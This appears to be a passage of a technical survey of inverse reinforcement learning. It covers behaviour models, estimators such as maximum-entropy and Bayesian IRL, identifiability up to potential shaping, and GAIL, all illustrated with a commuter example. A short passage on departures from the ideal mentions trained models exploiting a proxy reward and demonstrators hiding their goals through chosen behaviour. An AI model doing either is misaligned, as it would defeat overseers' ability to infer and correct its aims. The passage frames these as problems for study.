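# Inferring reward from behaviour when the demonstrator is imperfect, trained or strategic

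## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or outcome, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, the behaviour is observed and the reward function is unknown. Engineers use IRL where a reward is hard to write down, as it is for driving or clearing a table. Economists have worked on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same formulas. Imitation learning is the related problem of learning to act as someone else acts, with or without inferring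 a reward. In both problems, the observed agent is called the demonstrator and the observing system is called the learner.

### A commuter and two roads

Suppose a commuter can drive to work by a motorway, which takes 20 minutes, or by a road along a river, which takes 25. One morning she takes the river road. Several explanations fit her choice. The most obvious is that she likes the river enough to spend five more minutes driving. But she may also have heard of an accident on the motorway, never learned that the motorway is quicker, or turned left out of habit.

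Each of these explanations combines a claim about what she wants with a claim about how her wants lead to her driving. A hundred mornings of data would make the accident an unlikely explanation, but would do little to rule out the habit, which produces the same record as a love of rivers.

### The problem and its vocabulary

IRL usually describes such a situation as a Markov decision process. A state s is the situation the agent is in (the commuter at a junction), and an action a is something it can do there (turn left). A transition rule p(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function r(s,a) gives the reward for taking that action in that state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that the return from a run of behaviour is r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) and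 so on. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. One more quantity does most of the work in what follows: Q*(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′)],

where E is the average over the next states s′ that the transition rule allows.

The problem of inferring reward from behaviour goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Russell was motivated partly by the fact that people and animals pursue goals, but their reward functions can't be observed directly. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which posed the task as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". They wanted to use these algorithms to learn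 skills from experts and to find out what natural systems are optimising.

Ng and Russell began by characterising the set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which is useless because every policy is equally good under it. They therefore added preferences among the candidates. Their method favours rewards under which the demonstrator's action is much better than the next best action. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that it also penalises the size of the reward, so that the reward is zero in all but a few states. Identifiability is the separate question of whether better data could shrink the set to a single reward.

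Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, does not infer a reward. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the record of the demonstrator's behaviour, with states as inputs and actions as labels. It doesn't assume that the demonstrator's actions are good. When the learned policy is used, a small error can lead it into a state that the demonstrator never visited. The record has no example of what to do there, so more errors follow. For example, if the demonstrator is a driver who never leaves her lane, the record doesn't show how to steer back into it.

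A clone is also of little use once conditions change. It can reproduce how often the commuter takes the river road, but it can't predict what she would do if the city halved the motorway's travel time. An estimate of how many minutes the river is worth to her makes that prediction possible. Rawat and Rust describe a larger example from Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that there is almost no evidence of what a lower tax would do there. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what the same owners would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a reward function for Google Maps, with 360 million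 parameters fitted to 110 million trips. It improved route recommendations by 16 to 24% on a measure of route quality.

### The behaviour model

Each of these inferences needs a behaviour model, an assumed rule by which the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. The learner uses this rule to work backwards from actions to reward. The strictest rule assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best action, and it fails on ordinary data. If the commuter takes the river road on 73 of 100 otherwise identical mornings and the motorway on the other 27, the rule allows only rewards under which the two roads are exactly equal, and these cannot explain why she takes the river road more often.

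Most work therefore assumes that better actions are more likely without being certain. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator follows the rule

P(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to her. The coefficient β says how sharply she responds to differences in value. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best.

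The commuter's record gives a probability of 0.73 for the river road (A) and 0.27 for the motorway (B). Dividing the first by the second cancels the shared denominator, and taking logs gives ln(0.73/0.27) = β[Q*(A) − Q*(B)]. The left side is 0.99, so the river road is worth about 1/β more to her than the motorway. To convert this to minutes, suppose each minute of driving reduces her reward by one unit and the river adds w units. The 25-minute river road is then worth w − 25 and the 20-minute motorway −20, so w is about 5 + 1/β. The river is worth about 7 minutes of driving to her if β = 0.5, and about 15 if β = 0.1. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but the inferred value of the river more than doubles when the learner assumes she chooses more erratically.

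The rule has an oddity when choices come in sequence. It has the demonstrator err at every step, yet Q* values each action as though she would never err again. A soft-optimal demonstrator is consistent on this point. She maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, adding at each step (1/β)H(π), where H(π) = −Σπ(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of her policy in that state. Her choices follow the same exponential formula with Q* replaced by a soft value:

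Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V_soft(s′)], with V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ_soft(s,a)).

A smooth maximum replaces the maximum in the earlier equation, and it exceeds the value of the best action by at most (log of the number of actions)/β. Under this rule, a state is worth more if it leaves several good actions available.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal drivers choose differently. Three routes with the same reward lead from one place to another. One is direct, and the other two share a first stretch before they split. A Boltzmann-rational driver has two equally good options at the start and takes each half the time, so the direct route gets 50% of the trips and the others get 25% each. For a soft-optimal driver, the shared stretch has a value (log 2)/β higher than the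 direct route, so she chooses it two times in three and each route gets a third of the trips. The Boltzmann probabilities would also change on the return trip, even with the same roads and rewards, because the routes then split in a different place. Under the Boltzmann rule, the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

Economists derive the soft-optimal formula differently. They assume that the commuter always takes the option that is best for her, but that her reward on a given morning includes a private element the observer cannot see, such as a mood or an errand. If those private elements follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, her choices look random to the observer in exactly the soft-optimal way. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with matching scales, the two accounts give the same probabilities for every possible record,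 so no amount of observation could tell them apart. In the soft-optimal account, she likes some randomness for its own sake, though Rawat and Rust remark that it is unclear why anybody would. In the economists' account, the motorway suited her better on the 27 mornings she took it, which the Boltzmann rule counts as mistakes. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her rather than only predict her choices.

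### Three ways to estimate the reward

The first standard estimator, introduced in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), is meant to produce a learner that performs as well as the expert, even if it never recovers the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng used driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w·φ(s), where the features might be speed, distance to the next car or being off the road. The return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of feature expectations, meaning the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations also matches the expert's performance.

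The algorithm finds such a policy in a loop. It estimates the demonstrator's feature totals, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations, and starts from an arbitrary policy. It then looks for the weights, of bounded size, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is tiny, it stops. Otherwise it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and looks for new weights. When the loop ends, some mixture of the policies on the list comes close to μ_E. The guarantee is strong, but it depends on the features. If the demonstrator cares about something missing from φ, a policy can match the other features perfectly and still do badly by the demonstrator's standards.

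Ziebart and colleagues objected that many different mixtures of policies match the same feature totals. When the demonstrator is imperfect, the learner has to use a mixture, and matching gives no principle for choosing one. Margin methods also have trouble with imperfect demonstrators, since there may be no reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than everything else.

Their answer, maximum-entropy IRL, keeps the matching constraint and chooses, among all the distributions over paths that satisfy it, the one with the greatest entropy. That distribution expresses no preference between paths beyond what the feature totals require. Where actions have certain outcomes it takes the form

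P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where ζ is a path, f_ζ its feature totals, θ the reward weights and Z(θ) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Here β has disappeared into the scale of θ. Fitting the weights means making the demonstrated paths as probable as possible, and the gradient of the log-likelihood is simple:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ|θ) f_ζ.

The first term is the demonstrator's average total for each feature, and the second is the average total predicted from the current weights. If the demonstrator drives more river miles than predicted, the weight on river miles goes up.

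1. A backward pass starts from the destination and works out, for every state, the summed exponentiated reward of all the paths onward from it. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action.
2. A forward pass starts from the origin and spreads probability along those actions, which gives the expected number of visits to each state and so the predicted feature totals.
3. The weights move along the gradient, and the round begins again until the two sets of totals agree.

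The passes let the algorithm avoid listing every path, since there are exponentially many. The commuter has only two. Suppose the weight on each minute is fixed at −0.5 and the river's weight starts at zero. The model then predicts the river road on 7.6% of mornings, but the commuter took it on 73%. The gradient is the difference, 0.65, so the river's weight rises. It settles near 3.5, which is worth 7 minutes at 0.5 per minute, as found before. The weight on minutes had to come from outside the data because two routes give only one equation, which can't determine both weights.

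The 2008 method is an approximation when chance affects the outcome of an action. Rawat and Rust note that it tends to favour risky actions, because it counts randomness in the environment as part of the entropy. A 2010 revision counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, and it matches soft-optimal behaviour whether or not chance affects outcomes.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Twelve weeks of GPS data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments, with 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. They discarded short, circular and noisy trips, fitted the models to a fifth of the rest, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from origin and destination alone.

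| Predicted route | Share of distance in common with the driver's route | Trips at least 90% in common |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route under its weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model also gave the routes that drivers took almost three times the probability that the Boltzmann model did, on a geometric average. The soft-optimal rule therefore described these drivers better, though it improved route prediction by about 1.5 percentage points, while learning a reward instead of assuming that drivers minimise time improved it by up to 6 points. Nobody knows what the drivers wanted, so the test measures only how well the models predict routes, and a wrong reward could pass it if the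 behaviour model compensated for the error.

Both methods so far end with one set of weights and say little about how many others would have done as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the alternatives in view by computing a probability distribution over reward functions. The learner starts with a prior P(r), which may hold whatever it knows beforehand, and treats each observed action as evidence under the Boltzmann rule:

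P(r|data) ∝ P(r) · exp(β Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i; r)) / (normalising terms for each state).

With β = 0.5, the commuter takes the river road with probability 0.076 if the river is worth nothing to her and 0.73 if it is worth 7 minutes. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at first, a single morning on the river road raises the probability of the second from 50% to 91%. If she takes the motorway the next day, it falls to 74%, so a lapse makes the hypothesis less likely but does not rule it out.

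With realistic rewards there are far too many hypotheses to list, so the method samples them. It proposes a small change to its current reward, solves for the new Q*, and compares the two rewards' posterior probabilities. It always accepts a more probable reward, and accepts a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. Over a long run it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability, and the learner can report their average or spread. This takes a lot of computation because every proposal requires solving a planning problem. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method is a special case that finds the single most probable reward under a prior favouring rewards that are zero almost everywhere, so a method may have a prior even if none is stated.

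All three estimators, in their original form, require a known transition rule and must solve a planning problem repeatedly. Researchers developed adversarial methods largely to avoid these requirements. These methods train a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's.

### A language model as a policy

A language model can be described in the same terms. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens. A whole reply y to a prompt x can also be treated as a single action. Developers who tune a model by reinforcement learning start from a baseline model π₀, score its replies with a reward r(x,y), often the output of another model fitted to human judgements, and adjust the policy π to maximise the average reward minus λ·KL(π‖π₀). The KL term is the average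 of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the tuned model's own replies. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, so the penalty discourages replacing ordinary language with strings that happen to score well. The best policy under this penalty is π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ). This follows from Kang's proof that maximising expected value plus entropy gives exponential choice probabilities, with r/λ + log π₀ as the value. If λ is 0.5 and one reply scores a point more than another, the best policy multiplies the baseline odds of the first against the second by e², or about 7.4. A soft-optimal agent is the special case in which the baseline gives all replies equal probability and β is 1/λ. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

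### Departures from the ideal

The estimators suit a demonstrator who has one fixed aim, pursues it by a rule the learner knows, and behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. The commuter may not fit this description. She may decide by a rule that nobody has written down, or by one that differs from the learner's model, for example by giving too much weight to the traffic she can see and too little to the jam ten minutes ahead. She may be a poor driver, or new to the city and still learning her way around. If she knows that a navigation program is learning from her, she may drive so as to teach it. The program's suggestions may also change where she drives.

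When the demonstrator is a trained model, its behaviour reflects both a baseline and a proxy reward, which is the reward actually used in training and may differ from what the designers intended. The model may have learned to score well on that proxy in ways that nobody wanted. Any demonstrator, trained or not, may also have reason to hide its goals, in which case it chooses some of the recorded behaviour to conceal them.

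## An ideal demonstrator: what behaviour can and cannot settle

A learner cannot recover the demonstrator's reward function even if it has unlimited data, it knows how the environment responds to each action, and she follows the assumed behaviour model exactly. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why by separating two tasks. The first is estimating her policy, which is possible with enough data because the share of visits to a state on which she takes an action converges to the true probability. The second is inferring the reward from the policy, and more data of the same kind does not help with this.

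### The zero-reward problem

A demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals very little about her reward. Ng and Russell's preference for large margins excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal, but leaves many others. One of these assigns 1 to whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state and 0 to every other action. A reward like this can be constructed to fit any behaviour, and it doesn't explain why the demonstrator behaves that way.

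A demonstrator who varies her choices is more informative. Under the soft-optimal rule, a commuter whose reward is zero would take each road equally often, so we can rule out a zero reward if she takes the river road on 73% of mornings. We can also infer from her frequencies how much better one road is than the other, which we couldn't do if she always took the same road. Most identification theorems therefore assume soft-optimal behaviour.

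### What soft-optimal behaviour fixes

The soft-optimal rule can be written as π(a|s) = exp(β[Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)]). Taking logs, replacing Q_soft(s,a) with r(s,a) + γ·E[V_soft(s′)] (the soft Bellman equation) and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V_soft(s) − γ·E[V_soft(s′)].

The learner knows everything on the right except V_soft, and Cao and colleagues prove that the policy does not restrict it. The learner can choose any number v(s) for each state and substitute it for V_soft(s). The result is the only reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its soft value.

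Under that reward, Q_soft(s,a) is v(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s). The smooth maximum over actions is then v(s) + (1/β) log Σπ(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 entries. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 300 numbers, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom, one for each state.

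Any two rewards in the set differ by c(s) − γ·E[c(s′)], where c is the difference between their soft values. Adding a term of this form is called potential shaping, and c is the potential, so the theorem determines the reward only up to potential shaping. When c is constant, potential shaping adds the same constant to every reward.

### A junction that changes

Suppose the commuter reaches a junction where a left turn leads to the river road and a right turn to the motorway. Both roads lead to the office, where the trip ends. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose she turns left on 73% of mornings. One explanation is that she gets a reward of 1 for turning left and 0 for everything else. The left turn then has a value of 1 and the right turn 0, so under the soft-optimal rule she turns left with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%.

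Suppose the potential is 1.11 on the river road and zero everywhere else. Shaping subtracts 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 from the reward for the left turn and adds 1.11 to the reward for driving along the river. Under the new reward, she likes the river but is indifferent to the turn itself. The left turn is still worth 1, because it leads to the river one step later and the discounted reward there is 1. She therefore still turns left on 73% of mornings. A smaller positive potential would split the reward between the turn and the river.

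Then the city rebuilds the junction, so that the left turn leads to the motorway and the right turn to the river road.

| Reward | Left turns before | Left turns after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for turning left | 73% | 73% |
| 0.55 for turning left, 0.5 for the river road | 73% | 52% |
| 1.11 for the river road | 73% | 27% |

No record of the old junction, however long, could show which row is correct. If the learner chooses the first row and the last is correct, its policy earns 0.27 per trip by her standards, whereas her own policy would earn 0.73.

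This is consistent with a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, which Cao and colleagues discuss, that potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment. In that result, the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it changes when the roads change. A reward for a state and an action has the old destinations built into it. After the rebuilding, the left turn still carries the deduction for leading to the river, even though it no longer leads there.

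### When the ambiguity does no harm

If the junction stays as it is, the choice among these rewards makes no difference. Along any path, the shaping terms add up to

[c(s₀) − γc(s₁)] + γ[c(s₁) − γc(s₂)] + γ²[c(s₂) − γc(s₃)] + …

on average, and everything cancels except c(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves the consequence: every reward in the set gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount stay the same.

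Setting v to zero everywhere gives the simplest reward in the set, r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s). It rewards each action according to how often the demonstrator takes it, and behavioural cloning is enough to find it. With unlimited data, a learner that will act only in the demonstrator's environment therefore gains nothing from identifying her reward more closely. The ambiguity matters when the learner uses the reward in a different environment, and predicting behaviour under new conditions is one of the main reasons to infer a reward.

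*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises each source of data, and each use of a reward, by its invariances, which are the changes to the reward that leave the data or the result of the use unchanged. An ambiguity in the data is harmless if the intended use is also invariant to it. The comparison for a soft-optimal demonstrator is as follows.

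| Change to the reward | Visible in her behaviour? | Alters the best policy in the same environment? | Alters the best policy in a new environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant everywhere | No | No | No |
| Multiplying by a positive number | Only if β is known | No | No |
| Potential shaping, with the old transitions built in | No | No | Often |
| Changing the reward in states she cannot reach | No | No | If the new environment opens them up |

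Using the reward to describe what the demonstrator values is stricter, because every change to the reward that does not affect her behaviour then matters.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

One way to shrink the set is to assume that reward depends only on the state. Any two actions a and b in the same state then have the same reward, and subtracting one action's formula from the other's gives

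(1/β) log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ·(E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,b]).

Under this assumption, the commuter prefers the left turn only because of where it leads, not because they like turning left. The river road is therefore worth 1.11 more to them than the motorway.

Behaviour fixes the whole reward up to a constant only if the dynamics meet a further condition, that the actions lead to sufficiently varied places. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) states this as a condition on a matrix. Each action has a table of transition probabilities, and subtracting every other action's table from the first action's and stacking the differences gives the matrix. Its rank, which is the number of independent comparisons it contains, must be one less than the number of states. The commuter's trip has four states and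 one real choice, so the rank is 1, but it would need to be 3. Her behaviour shows how she compares the two roads but not how she compares the junction with the office.

AIRL, an adversarial method described in the next section, uses a state-only reward for this reason. This assumes that the demonstrator cares only about which states she reaches, not which actions she takes, and we may be unable to test this assumption from her behaviour. If she turns left towards a river because she likes turning left, a learner that assumes a state-only reward will wrongly conclude that she likes rivers.

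Economists more often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, typically doing nothing. Kang traces the classical identification result for this "anchor action" to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The known reward gives one equation per state for the unknown values v(s), and these equations have exactly one solution because γ is below 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the idea to a known average reward over several actions, which helps when no single action is common enough to serve as an anchor. Its estimator fits the policy with a classifier and then the values by regression.

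The anchor has to be true, not just convenient. If an economist sets the reward for turning right and for driving along either road to zero, the commuter's record yields a reward of 1 for turning left, whatever she likes. This convention is harmless for comparing policies at the old junction, but it gives the wrong forecast for the new one if what she likes is the river.

### Several environments, discounts or demonstrators

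Watching the commuter before and after the rebuilding would settle the question without such an assumption. Let x be the extra reward she gets from turning left, and y the discounted advantage of reaching the river road. Her choices at the old junction give x + y = 1. If she turns left on 27% of mornings at the new one, then x − y = −1, so x = 0 and y = 1, which means she likes the river. If she still turns left on 73% of mornings, the same equations give x = 1 and y = 0.

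Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, provided that behaviour in both is soft-optimal for the same reward. Rolland and colleagues give a computable test for "sufficiently different". The reward formula must yield the same reward in both environments, which produces a system of linear equations whose unknowns are the soft values in each. With n states there are 2n unknowns, and the reward is identified exactly when the system has rank 2n − 1, which leaves only the constant undetermined.

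Rolland and colleagues ran the check on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and found the required rank of 35 every time. In a grid of 100 squares, changing the chance that a move went astray from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to pass the check. These tests used exact transition probabilities. With estimated ones, a small error can change the rank, so they also derived a safety margin that the estimated system has to clear.

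The two sets of behaviour can also come from demonstrators who face the same environment but discount the future differently. If the commuter likes the river and her discount is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the river road attracts her less and she turns left on 64% of mornings. If she likes turning left, she still does so on 73% of mornings. Rolland and colleagues found that identifying the reward from two demonstrators with known discounts requires exactly the same condition on the dynamics as identifying a state-only reward from one demonstrator. In practice, the requirement that both people share a reward function may be harder to meet, since two commuters need not like rivers equally. Rolland and colleagues suggest avoiding this requirement by following one demonstrator as her environment changes over time.

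Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can also let the learner identify the reward from one environment, if the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows the payoff at the end. The demonstrator's last decision then depends only on the immediate reward and that payoff, while her earlier decisions also depend on what comes later. For example, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough if each action's outcome is certain, the demonstrator can stay in her starting state, and she can reach every state from there within d steps. The learner has to see many runs up to the deadline.

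A learner can't identify some features of a reward, however many demonstrators it observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with a variable that the demonstrators' actions can't affect, such as the weather or the stock market. The commuter may love rain or hate it, but she can't make it rain, so her choices don't reveal which. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of her choices as long as she can't control the weather.

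A learner therefore often doesn't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward compatible with two demonstrators is certain to work in a third environment exactly when a demonstrator in that environment would add no information about the reward. They tested this in a grid with wind, where no number of demonstrators can identify the reward. After four demonstrators with different wind patterns, a fifth added no information, and the recovered reward produced the best policy under a wind pattern that none of them had faced.

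Their other example is a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Identification required a system of rank 799, but this one had rank 552. The reward still transferred from two environments with mild fluctuations to one with fluctuations at least 15 times as large. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could recover the weights exactly. Both examples are simulations in which the demonstrator is built to obey the model.

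### Environments chosen by the learner

If demonstrations in different environments are informative, a learner that can choose the environments should need fewer of them. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can change an object's weight much more cheaply than it can pay a skilled operator to move the object again. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner pick environments from a fixed list and ask for a demonstration in each.

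Their method measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour in an environment would change if the reward weights changed slightly in a given direction. If the behaviour would not change, demonstrations in that environment give no information about that direction. The learner first goes through the list in order until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then always requests the environment that would most reduce the uncertainty left by earlier demonstrations.

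Villin and colleagues prove that the learner's worst shortfall across the list then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and that the length of the list doesn't affect this rate after the opening phase. In an environment outside the list, any part of the reward that no listed environment reveals adds an error that more demonstrations can't reduce. The proof assumes that β is known and that the reward is linear in known features. The guarantee loosens in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of the model.

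The experiments tested the method on sets of 100 small mazes with rewards at three goals. A learner that actively chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes, where walls block every goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the squares she can reach are worth the same to her. The proof covers only the version with the opening phase, which needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up, so the theory is more conservative than necessary.

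In another test, the learners saw 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments and then faced 1,000 new environments. The table gives each learner's worst shortfall, multiplied by 100.

| Learner | Worst shortfall in new environments |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 12.6 |
| Active choice after an opening phase | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 20.0 |
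| Reward inferred from one environment | 24.4 |

The last two rows are directly relevant to the case for inferring rewards. When the demonstrations came from a single environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than a plain copy of the behaviour, even though the demonstrator fitted the model perfectly.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a similar rate for a single, fixed environment. In earlier guarantees, the mismatch between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's fell as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so ten times the data cut it about threefold. The paper proves that the mismatch falls as 1/n, so ten times the data cuts it tenfold, and that the squared error in the reward weights falls at the same rate. The result assumes linear rewards, soft-optimal policies for the learner and a fixed horizon, but the demonstrator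 need not visit every state. If the demonstrator doesn't fit the model, the estimate approaches the best-fitting reward at the same rate.

They also show that, when actions have deterministic outcomes and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor. However, their measure of error scales each direction by how strongly behaviour responds to it. Errors that behaviour can't reveal aren't counted, so the learner may converge quickly and still be left with a set of rewards it can't tell apart.

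### Choosing one reward from the set

A learner that has to act in a new environment, and can't get more data, needs a rule for picking a reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, prefer simple rewards. For demonstrators whose aims may change over time, they look for the reward that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes, or with the fewest underlying features. They give an efficient algorithm that solves the first problem exactly, and an approximation for the second. This works well if people's aims are stable or simple, which the behaviour alone cannot confirm.

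Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, assume that the learner has no such knowledge. They sort existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits the behaviour and treat it as the right one. Others guard against the worst of the rewards that fit, which can make them very cautious and hard to compute. The rest average over the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli favour this approach but find a flaw in the usual average, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. This makes some policies more likely than others before the demonstrator has done anything.

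One approach uses a prior that limits the values a reward produces instead of the reward itself. Under this prior, every policy is equally likely in the original environment, and the average reward, or centroid, has a simple formula. For a demonstrator who always takes the best action, the centroid is 1 for the actions she takes and 0 for the alternatives in the states she visits. For a soft-optimal demonstrator who can reach every state, it is log π(a|s), up to scale. The learner can estimate either centroid from demonstrations alone, without knowing the transition rule.

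The soft-optimal centroid is the same reward as setting v to zero, so it carries over to new environments in the same way. Lazzati and Metelli tested their centroids in a grid where the new environment reversed the direction keys, so that pressing left moved the agent right. The resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrator's key presses, which is right only if the demonstrator cared about the keys themselves rather than where they led. At the rebuilt junction, a planner that maximises the centroid always turns left onto the motorway, even for a commuter who loves the river.

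## Copying a demonstrator through an adversarial game

A learner that only has to act as the demonstrator does need not choose among the rewards that could explain the behaviour. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, noted that researchers often judge an IRL algorithm by the behaviour its reward produces. They asked why a learner should do the computation needed to infer a reward when it must still work out how to act. Their method, GAIL, trains a classifier called the discriminator to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The discriminator's output serves as the learner's reward, so the learner improves by becoming harder to distinguish from the demonstrator.

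### Matching visits instead of inferring a reward

GAIL compares occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π).

If the commuter turns left at the junction on 73% of mornings and γ is 0.9, her occupancy measure is 0.73 for the left turn, 0.27 for the right turn, and 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66 for driving along the river one step later. These numbers contain the same information as her policy, because dividing 0.73 by the total for the junction recovers her probability of turning left. They also determine her return under any reward r, because that return is the sum of ρ(s,a)r(s,a) over all states and actions.

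Ho and Ermon considered a learner that uses maximum-entropy IRL to infer a reward, with no restriction on the reward function, and then finds the best policy for it. They proved that this policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The inferred rewards act as Lagrange multipliers, which the algorithm adjusts until the learner's occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's. A learner that needs only the policy can therefore try to match the occupancy measure directly.

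Matching the recorded behaviour exactly would be a bad goal with real data, because a finite record leaves out most of what the demonstrator might have done, and the learner would have to avoid all of it. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching solves this by comparing only the totals of a few chosen features, but a learner can match those totals without behaving much like the demonstrator. GAIL instead trains a neural network to detect differences between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's.

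### The game and the training loop

Let D(s,a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that they came from the learner.) The discriminator tries to make the following expression as large as possible, and the learner tries to make it as small as possible:

E_demonstrator[log D(s,a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π).

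The first two terms are large when the discriminator classifies both sets of data correctly. The third is an optional bonus for randomness in the learner's policy, with weight λ. With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a constant. This divergence measures how far apart the occupancy measures are, and the learner minimises it by playing the game.

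Training repeats three steps.

1. The learner acts in the environment with its current policy and records the states and actions.
2. The discriminator's weights move a little in the direction that raises D on the demonstrator's data and lowers it on the learner's.
3. The learner takes one step of reinforcement learning with −log(1 − D(s,a)) as its reward. Ho and Ermon limit how far this step can change the policy, because the reward estimates are noisy.

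The loop doesn't need a known transition rule or a full solution to a planning problem. To show how the loop settles at the commuter's junction, the table gives the best discriminator and the resulting rewards for three policies the learner might have.

| Learner's left turns | D for left | Reward for left | D for right | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
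| 73% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.31 |

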